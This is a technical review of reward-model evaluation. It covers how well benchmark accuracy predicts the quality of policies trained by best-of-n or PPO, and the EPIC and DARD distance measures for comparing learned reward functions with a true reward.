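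*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlation. The paper introduces a successor to RewardBench built mostly from unpublished questions by real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, covering maths, coding, factual recall and following instructions. Across the models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score of the chosen responses. Most of the seven benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so this result depends much less on a gold model than earlier ones did.

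Malik and colleagues chose Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy because it was fairly weak. They also tried three stronger language models, but so many of the 16 responses were then correct that the choice between them revealed little about the reward model. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to policies whose responses vary widely in quality.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, report a similar result for a specialised field, counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Accuracy on their benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the outcome of best-of-16, compared with 0.63 for accuracy on RewardBench 2. Their significance levels imply that they tested nine reward models, which is too few to show that the two correlations differ. Benchmark accuracy and the best-of-16 outcome also overlap, because the benchmark counts what the counsellor in the case wrote as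 the correct response, and the outcome is the similarity of the chosen response to a counsellor's reference response. A reward model that favoured counsellor-like wording would do well on both, even if the responses it chose did not help clients.

### What changed under PPO

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

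| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 outcome | PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

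The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

Very low accuracy did predict a bad policy. The reward model that scored 6.1, far below chance, lowered the policy's score to 38.0. But among the nine reward models that matched the policy, accuracy varied by 19 points while PPO outcomes varied by only 1.2. The correlation is about −0.26, which for nine models is no evidence of a relation in either direction. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for PPO but not sufficient.

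The three most accurate reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, performed best of the 17 in best-of-16 sampling. Under PPO they barely improved the policy, and the most accurate one raised its score by only 0.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu share a base model and differ only in their later training, so a fairly subtle mismatch was enough to reverse the ranking. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

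The two reward models trained on other prompts are closer to domain adaptation than the nine matched models, because PPO used them on prompts unlike those in their labelled data. RewardBench 2, a general accuracy test, didn't reveal this mismatch. The two models scored higher on it than seven of the matched models, yet both produced worse policies than all nine.

Accuracy and PPO outcome have a correlation of about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 when the three trained on flipped labels are excluded. Accuracy can therefore look like a strong predictor or a misleading one in the same experiment, depending on whether the analysis includes reward models that no developer would use.

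Malik and colleagues recorded each policy at its best point during training, over several hyperparameter settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still get its peak score. Someone adapting a reward model to a new domain has no true reward to measure against and might train past that peak.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two responses before giving a verdict. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, agreed with the labels on 74.1% and 74.7% of pairs in HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and were within a point of each other on two further benchmarks. The researchers then used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy by PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation, while the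 average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

One possible explanation, based on the written comparisons, is that a reward model can pick the better response for the wrong reason. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the better response is the more sympathetic one. A reward model can pick it because that response contains a bulleted list. The verdict counts as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

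Lai and colleagues therefore counted a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reasons were right. On HelpSteer3, this stricter score had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.96 for the stricter score and 0.38 and 0.22 for ordinary accuracy.

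These correlations appear to rest on seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast between accuracy and the stricter score. Without it, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. There is no reason to discard RRM-32B, since it is a real failure that accuracy missed, but one case isn't enough to establish how often accuracy misses such failures.

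The stricter score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. Its judgements agreed well with human ones on the 53 examples that Lai and colleagues checked. Reward models that output only a score, including most of those in work on domain adaptation, give no reasons to check.

### Six reward models for personal preferences

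*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can identify which of two good answers suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one answer that meets the user's requirements and one that avoids them. Human raters found both kinds of answer accurate and relevant. The researchers then used six reward models to guide a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger language model check its answers against the users' requirements.

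Accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the outcome of best-of-16 and 0.37 with the outcome of PPO. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, but they tested only six models, too few to support that conclusion. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each reward model's accuracy, not for the correlation.

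The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, was right on only 54% of pairs on average, yet it produced the second-best policy under both algorithms. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. As with RRM-32B, the study's apparent result depends on one surprising reward model.

PPO also gave erratic results. With the largest Skywork reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society and culture, even though the reward model was more accurate on society and culture (72%) than on lifestyle (67%). Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the optimiser may have contributed to these results as much as the reward model did.

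### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones did. They trained T5 language models, which were small and old even then, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers stopped reward-model training at different points to get accuracies from 44–64% at the low end to 69–77% at the high end. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

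Three other learned reward models judged those policies, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. The best reward models under test reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the judges were hardly more accurate than the models they were checking. The judges' limited accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, because any errors they shared with the most accurate reward models should have helped the policies trained on those models. But it does mean that people might not have preferred the winning policies.

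Choosing the best of many policies also tends to favour reward models of middling accuracy. If 20 reward models trained equally good policies, and only noise separated their scores, the most accurate reward model would come first one time in 20. Chen and colleagues looked for the best combination of reward model and length of training, so chance had many opportunities to affect which one came first.

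Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward models that produced the best policies gave more suitable rewards. For relevance and completeness, those rewards varied more than the rewards from the most accurate model, which fits the later finding that a policy learns slowly when its responses all score alike. For factuality, they varied less. However, Chen and colleagues measured variation over the course of training, not among responses to the same prompt, so we can't properly test that explanation with their data. They acknowledge that using one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture limits how far the result applies.

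Later experiments with larger models support the weaker claim that extra accuracy stops helping beyond some level, rather than that it does harm. Among the nine matched reward models of Malik and colleagues, a moderately accurate one, which scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, produced the best PPO policy. But that policy beat the one from the second most accurate reward model by only 0.3 points.

### Why the correlations differ

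The table lists the main results. For Lai and colleagues, it uses accuracy on HelpSteer3. The figures for subsets and the PPO figures for Malik and colleagues are calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation of accuracy with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO, no KL penalty | 0.61 (Spearman) |
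| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO with KL penalty | 0.72 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues, without flipped labels | 14 | PPO with KL penalty | −0.72 (Pearson) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | 0.37 (Pearson) |
| Lai and colleagues, without RRM-32B | 6 | PPO | 0.81 (Pearson) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 (Spearman) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO, no KL penalty | 0.37 (Spearman) |
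| Zhou and colleagues | 9 | Best-of-16 | 0.70 (Spearman) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of reward models in each study. Malik and colleagues studied 113 models that ranged from poor to excellent. Lai and colleagues studied seven, all with accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3, so accuracy could do little to distinguish them.

How closely the test matches the reward model's intended use also matters, and it matters more under PPO than under best-of-n. Wen and colleagues found that rewriting the prompts weakened the link between accuracy and policy quality. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on different prompts from the policy did worse than their accuracy suggested.

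Best-of-n also resembles an accuracy test more than PPO does, because it only ranks responses from the starting policy and ignores the gaps between their scores. The two studies that tested more than six reward models and reported results for both algorithms found a closer link between accuracy and policy quality under best-of-n.

The effect of optimisation pressure is harder to assess because most of these studies report one outcome per reward model. The correlation of 0.87 describes light optimisation, since it comes from best-of-16 sampling, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8, against 6.2 for best-of-1,280. Among these results, only the KL-penalty test by Wen and colleagues shows how the predictive value of accuracy changes with pressure.

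### Two versions of one model

A developer who has adapted a reward model wants to compare two versions, perhaps with accuracies of 70% and 73%. Even a very high correlation between accuracy and policy quality across many dissimilar models is little help in that comparison.

Suppose policy quality depends on a reward model's accuracy and on everything else about the model, and that the two vary independently and are normally distributed. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across a large collection of models, a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and policy quality implies that everything else has a standard deviation equivalent to 6.8 points of accuracy. When two models are 10 points apart, the more accurate one then produces the better policy 85% of the time. When they are 3 points apart, the figure is 62%. If accuracy had a standard deviation of only 2 points and everything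 else varied as before, the correlation would drop to 0.28, even though each point of accuracy would have the same effect on policy quality.

Two versions of one reward model have the same size and architecture and much of the same training, so they may differ less in other respects than unrelated models do. That would make accuracy a better guide than the 62% suggests. But a one-point gain in accuracy may also predict a smaller gain in policy quality. Across unrelated models, higher accuracy tends to accompany a stronger base model and better data, which probably help on all kinds of responses, including those that a policy produces only after optimisation. Adaptation can raise accuracy on the target test pairs without bringing these broader benefits.

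There is little evidence on closely related reward models, and it is not encouraging. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on increasing portions of one dataset, from a tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for these ten than for a set of reward models built on language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues suggest that the ten were too similar in accuracy. The nine matched reward models of Malik and colleagues were also closely related, differing mainly in training data, learning rate and length of training. A narrow range of accuracy can't explain the result for these nine, because their accuracies differed by up to 19 points.

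Lai and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after comparison. They took two language models that could already act as judges and retrained each in two ways, rewarding either all correct verdicts or only those with sound reasons. They then trained a policy against every version. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs, built from RewardBench 2, in which the judge chose the correct response.

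| Reward model | Accuracy | Average score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 82.7% | 58.1 |
| Retrained on verdicts | 89.2% | 57.6 |
| Retrained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 87.9% | 59.1 |
| Retrained on verdicts | 88.1% | 59.4 |
| Retrained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 61.7 |

Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model on verdicts raised its accuracy by 6.5 points but made the policy half a point worse. Adding the check on reasons left accuracy almost the same but improved the policy by 2.1 points. For the larger model, the version with the highest accuracy also trained the best policy. Differences of half a point could easily be noise, and each average covers eight benchmarks that did not all move together. Still, only one of the two retrained 8-billion-parameter models beat the original on policy quality, although accuracy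 alone would have suggested about the same improvement from both.

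## How does EPIC compare reward functions without training a policy?

Accuracy was an unreliable guide in those experiments, and measuring policy outcomes took a lot of resources. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed directly measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true reward, using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

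EPIC first removes the differences between two reward functions that can't change the best policy, then measures how well the rewards agree on what remains. Subtracting one reward from the other and averaging the differences wouldn't work, because two reward functions can produce very different numbers and still have the same best policy.

### Different numbers, same best policy

EPIC comes from general reinforcement learning, where a policy takes many actions in a row. At each step, the policy starts in a state s, takes an action a and reaches a new state s'. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to this transition. The policy's return is the sum of its rewards, with each reward counting γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

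Suppose a robot is in room A or room B and can stay or switch at each step. The discount factor is 0.9. One designer gives it 1 point for every step that ends in room B. Another gives it 10 points for entering B, takes away 10 for leaving, and gives nothing for staying in either room.

If the robot starts in A, both designs give it the same return whatever it does. For example, going to B and staying there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the first design and a single reward of 10 under the second. Switching rooms at every step earns 5.26 under both. If the robot starts in B, its return is exactly 10 lower under the second design than under the first, whatever it does. The two designs therefore have the same best policy.

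The second design is a shaped version of the first. Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. In the example Φ is 0 in room A and 10 in room B, so the reward for staying in B changes from 1 to 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. Over a long run, the potential added on reaching each state cancels the potential subtracted on the next step, and only the starting state's potential is left. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as entering room B does. No policy can raise its return by looping, because the discounted total is the same for every policy.

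In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it either. They also proved that any other change may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other.

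### Removing the shaping

EPIC converts each reward function to a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of one reward:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The lowercase letters stand for the transition in question. S and S' are states drawn independently from one distribution, A is an action drawn from another, and E is the average over all three.

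Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term, and the other three terms cancel this. The second term adds the discounted average reward for random moves out of s'. Shaping subtracts Φ(s') from the reward for each of these moves, so the second term contributes −γΦ(s') and cancels the γΦ(s') in the first. The third term subtracts the average reward for random moves out of s, which shaping has lowered by Φ(s), so it cancels the −Φ(s). The second and third terms also introduce multiples of the average potential of a random next state, which is a constant, and the fourth term cancels these.

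In the two-room example, if the random states are equally likely to be A or B, the second design has an average reward of 5 for moves out of A, −5 for moves out of B and 0 overall. Entering B then has a canonical reward of 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5.

| Move | First design | Second design | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
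| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

EPIC samples the next state S' without considering which states the policy could reach from s. The canonical form therefore doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so the comparison remains valid if they change. However, EPIC also uses the scores of impossible transitions, where a learned reward may be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) tries to fix this weakness.

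### Measuring what remains

The second step compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a set of transitions with their frequencies that the evaluator chooses. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the canonical rewards on those transitions, then

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, and 0.99 gives 0.07. Rescaling a reward doesn't affect the correlation, so it doesn't affect the distance.

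EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that lead to the same policy. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends to. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a lower-reward route to stay away from squares with a large penalty. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 whether or not the agent slips.

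In practice, the evaluator estimates both steps from samples. For a simple task in which a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons between reward functions in 17 seconds, precise to within about 0.01. They estimated that training the policies would take four hours.

A simpler method correlates the total returns of whole episodes. On the same task, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, because the episodes began in random places and shaping changes the return by a different amount for each starting place.

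### What EPIC measures for text

A language model that answers a prompt once takes a single action. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and then the episode ends. No reward comes after the end, so the second term of the canonical form is zero. The fourth is the same for every response and doesn't affect a correlation. This leaves

C(R)(x, y) = R(x, y) − average score of responses to x

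for a prompt x and response y. Strictly, EPIC picks the random action without regard to the state, which would mean scoring each prompt with answers to other prompts. Averaging over responses to the prompt itself makes more sense for text and cancels shaping equally well.

For text, EPIC subtracts each prompt's mean score to remove arbitrary offsets between prompts, then correlates the results. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a reward depends only on the state reached, its canonical form is the reward minus its overall mean, so EPIC can correlate the raw rewards directly.

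EPIC considers only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. If adaptation shrank every gap tenfold, the EPIC distance would stay the same, even though the policy might learn much more slowly. The distance can also be positive when the reward model and the true reward agree on the best response to every prompt. This would happen if the reward model ranked everything perfectly but had gaps twice as large on some prompts as on others.

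### From distance to regret

The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues limits how much true reward is at stake. Take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and the policy that is optimal for the true reward R. The difference between their true returns is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do.

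The 16 comes from three steps. Once both rewards are in canonical form and on a common scale, they differ by at most 2D on average over the coverage distribution. An optimal policy may concentrate on the transitions where they differ most, which can make the error up to K times larger at each step, and the discounted sum over all steps adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The error can count twice, because the learned reward may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the one it prefers, so the total is at most 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to the original units multiplies this by at most 4‖R‖₂, because the canonical form adds up four terms that are each no larger than ‖R‖₂.

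K is the smallest number such that, for every transition and every time step,

K × frequency under the coverage distribution ≥ frequency under either optimal policy

If a transition makes up 2% of the coverage distribution and an optimal policy makes it 20% of the time at some step, K is at least 10. Importance weighting uses the same ratio, with the target domain in place of the optimal policy. Domain shift therefore affects the bound through K. If the coverage distribution is all English and the optimal policy writes Korean, K is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

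Choosing Korean coverage solves only part of the problem. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always produces the highest-scoring response to each prompt. If that response makes up a millionth of the coverage for its prompt, K is a million. The developer can't calculate K in advance, because it depends on what the policy will write after optimisation. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of all plausible transitions, but not of impossible ones.

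Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if D is below 1/(8K‖R‖₂). If ‖R‖₂ is 0.5, D must be below 0.25 when K is 1 and below 0.0025 when K is 100.

But a large distance doesn't prove that the policy will be bad. For example, in an environment where actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return under any given reward. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, whereas the later bounds in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cover any pair of policies.

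### The maze experiments

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to travel around a wall to a goal. They trained one reward model directly on true reward values, one on comparisons between short stretches of movement, and two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from an expert's demonstrations. AIRL trains a policy, called the generator, alongside the reward model. The reward model learns to distinguish the generator's behaviour from the expert's, while the generator learns to score well on that reward.

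The researchers measured each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, which came from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched back and forth between the two. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in an unseen maze with the wall in a different place. The returns below are true returns averaged over nine runs, and values closer to zero are better.

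| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from true values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
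| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with low distances produced high returns in both mazes, and the rewards ranked in the same order under all three coverage distributions. But two of the rewards were very good and two were very bad, so this result tests only whether EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, not whether it can rank similar rewards. Among the bad rewards, the distance under the mixture ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9, though the returns were similar.

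The AIRL generators reached the goal, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same two rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generator took but not on those a new policy tries while learning. Anyone who judged these rewards by the generators would have accepted them, but the EPIC distances, all above 0.4, indicated a problem. A reward model that adapts alongside a policy could have the same problem.

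### A reward built to fool the test

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make distance measures fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it failed in both mazes.

A random policy rarely reaches that spot, and an expert almost never does. Under expert coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Under random coverage it was 0.017, which made Mirage look better than either of the successful learned rewards. That estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.035, probably because it depended on a few chance visits. The mixture went around the wall like the expert and then moved randomly, so it visited the spot often enough to give a distance of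 0.397.

Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined the random policy to a small square that didn't contain the goal, the distance for the reward learned from true values rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the same as for an unrelated reward. The distance for Mirage in the same square was 0.00003.

### Junk responses under EPIC

The junk-response example has the same structure as Mirage. As before, junk answers have a true value of −3, and scores on ordinary answers correlate with their true values at 0.59 for the unadapted model and 0.81 for the adapted one. Because EPIC uses the scores themselves, suppose that the adapted model scores junk at +4 and the unadapted model scores it at −4, and that every prompt has the same mix of answers. If junk makes up a share p of the coverage distribution, the correlation with the true reward is

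(r − 3jp) / √((1 + 9p)(1 + 16p))

where r is the correlation on ordinary answers and j is the junk score. The table compares the resulting EPIC distances with the accuracy of the two models on random pairs from the same distribution, leaving out pairs of two junk answers.

| Junk in coverage | EPIC distance, unadapted | EPIC distance, adapted | Accuracy, unadapted | Accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
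| 0% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 70% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 71% | 78% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.66 | 73% | 72% |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.90 | 84% | 43% |

When 1% of the test answers are junk, as in the starting policy's own answers, accuracy clearly favours the adapted model and EPIC shows almost no difference between the two models. Neither result reveals that best-of-64 sampling with the adapted model gives worse answers than picking at random. With 30% junk, both measures strongly favour the unadapted model, so the choice of test answers matters more here than the choice of measure.

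EPIC is more sensitive to the problem than accuracy is because it gives more weight to large errors. It ranks the unadapted model higher once junk passes 0.9% of the coverage, while accuracy does so only at 4.8%. If the adapted model scored junk at 8 instead of 4, its EPIC distance at 1% junk would rise from 0.44 to 0.54, but its accuracy would stay the same.

A developer who doesn't know about the junk can't decide to include more of it. One solution is to copy the mixture that exposed Mirage by combining answers from the starting policy with answers that score highly on the adapted model. Best-of-64 sampling with that model picks junk 47% of the time, so an equal mixture of its answers and the starting policy's would contain about 24% junk. This requires no training, but it uses optimisation to find the errors, and someone still has to assign true values to the selected answers.

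### Later results

Researchers have since used EPIC on larger reward models, with mixed results. Rocamonde and colleagues used vision-language models, which compare images with text, to score how well a simulated humanoid matched a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Across four models of increasing size, the EPIC distance from human labels fell smoothly, but the success rate of the trained policies was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest. The distance ranked the models sensibly but didn't indicate the model size at which the policies would start to succeed.

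Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, measured EPIC distances before and after adapting vision-language reward models to four simulated control tasks. They adapted the models without new labels, by training them to reflect known features of each task. For example, a pole leaning left should score the same as one leaning right by the same angle. The distance from the true reward fell in all four tasks, from 0.43 to 0.28 in the best case and from 0.34 to 0.31 in the worst, and policies learned faster. But the reward models adapted while the policies were training, so the faster learning doesn't show how well the finished reward models train a policy. The researchers had also trained the starting models on the true reward until those models could partly solve each task.

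*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports less encouraging results for systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward that came with the task. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance rose slightly over five rounds. It also hardly predicted the policies' benchmark scores, with a Spearman correlation of −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks. Both correlations would be clearly negative if smaller distances meant better policies.

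Several features of that study may have hidden a relationship. On the robot-arm tasks, average distances varied little, falling between about 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The benchmark measured whether the robot completed the task, which can happen even when the reward differs from the reference. Training time was also limited, which favored rewards that were easy to learn from, and EPIC deliberately ignores the shaping that can make learning easier. All the transitions came from a competent policy, the kind of coverage under which Mirage looked perfect.

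### Is a distance better than training a policy?

Gleave and colleagues make two objections to judging a reward by training a policy on it, apart from the computation required. One is that a good reward can produce a bad policy if the optimiser performs poorly. In their own results for the unseen maze, policies trained on the true reward earned −6.6, less than the −5.0 earned by policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons. With perfect optimisation, no policy could beat one trained on the true reward, so the optimiser must have fallen short.

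Their other objection is that a bad reward can pass the test. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The policy chooses A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy chooses C, the worst of the three. This objection is serious for a reward model that moves between domains, because the outcomes available in the target domain may differ from those in the test.

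The Mirage results favour policy training, however. Policies trained on this reward failed, even though EPIC missed the error with two of the three coverage distributions. Gleave and colleagues reply that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including policy training, can only assess it on the transitions the test visits. They are right, but optimisation finds overrated transitions more readily than a fixed sample does. They recommend reporting EPIC distances in addition to policy results.

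### A true reward to compare with

EPIC's main practical limitation is that it needs a true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes distance measures as particularly suitable when a dataset already contains true rewards. Simulated tasks usually have true rewards. For text, ordinary comparisons aren't enough, because EPIC's correlation needs numerical rewards and comparisons record only which response won, not by how much.

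When there is no true reward to compare against, people can sometimes supply the values. Rocamonde and colleagues had no true reward for kneeling, so they labelled whether each image showed the humanoid kneeling and measured the EPIC distance from those labels. This works for a task with a clear goal. For legal answers in Korean, the developer would need several numerical ratings per prompt from the few people who can judge such answers.

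A gold model can also stand in for the true reward. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the gold model plus the gold model's distance from the true reward. If the gold model is within 0.1 of the true reward and the learned reward is 0.2 from the gold model, the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true reward. All three distances must use the same coverage distribution, so the gold model must also be accurate on any unusual responses that optimisation might favour.

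If there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and looking for clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right, because several methods produced similar results. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the adapted models all started from the same English labels, because they may share the same errors.

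## Where does EPIC fail on learned rewards, and what has replaced it?

EPIC can misjudge a learned reward even when there is a true reward to compare it against, because its canonical form includes scores for impossible moves. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model never sees such a move in training, so the score it gives is arbitrary.

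One test demonstrated the problem with a reward built to equal a shaped version of the true reward for possible moves and random noise for impossible ones. Policies trained on it did well, because no policy can make an impossible move. But its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 in one environment and 0.53 in another, not far from the 0.71 expected of unrelated rewards.

### Sampling possible moves

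Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which changes only the canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here A is a random action, S' is a state that A could lead to from s, and S'' is a state that A could lead to from s'. A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, supplies both S' and S''. The potentials of s and s' cancel as they do in EPIC, and those of S' and S'' cancel among the added terms.

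Suppose a robot in a long corridor can move one square left or right, and it moves from square 5 to square 6. S' is then 4 or 6, and S'' is 5 or 7. The last term still includes one impossible move, from 4 to 7, whereas EPIC would score jumps between any two squares.

The researchers tested both distances in two simulated environments. In one, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and in the other, a robot arm had to reach a target. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on moves by a random policy, and the true returns of policies trained on it.

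| Reward | EPIC, balls | DARD, balls | Return, balls | EPIC, arm | DARD, arm | Return, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward, shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from values, with impossible moves in training | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Learned from values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
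| Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The two rewards learned from values support the diagnosis. Policies trained on them were equally good, but EPIC gave a small distance only to the reward whose training included impossible moves.

A useful distance should correlate negatively with return. For the robot arm, the correlations calculated from the table are −0.68 for DARD and 0.03 for EPIC. For the balls, they are −0.21 for DARD and 0.26 for EPIC, but the true reward distorts both figures because it has a distance of zero and was harder to learn from than its shaped version. Excluding the true reward changes the correlations to −0.97 for DARD and −0.32 for EPIC.

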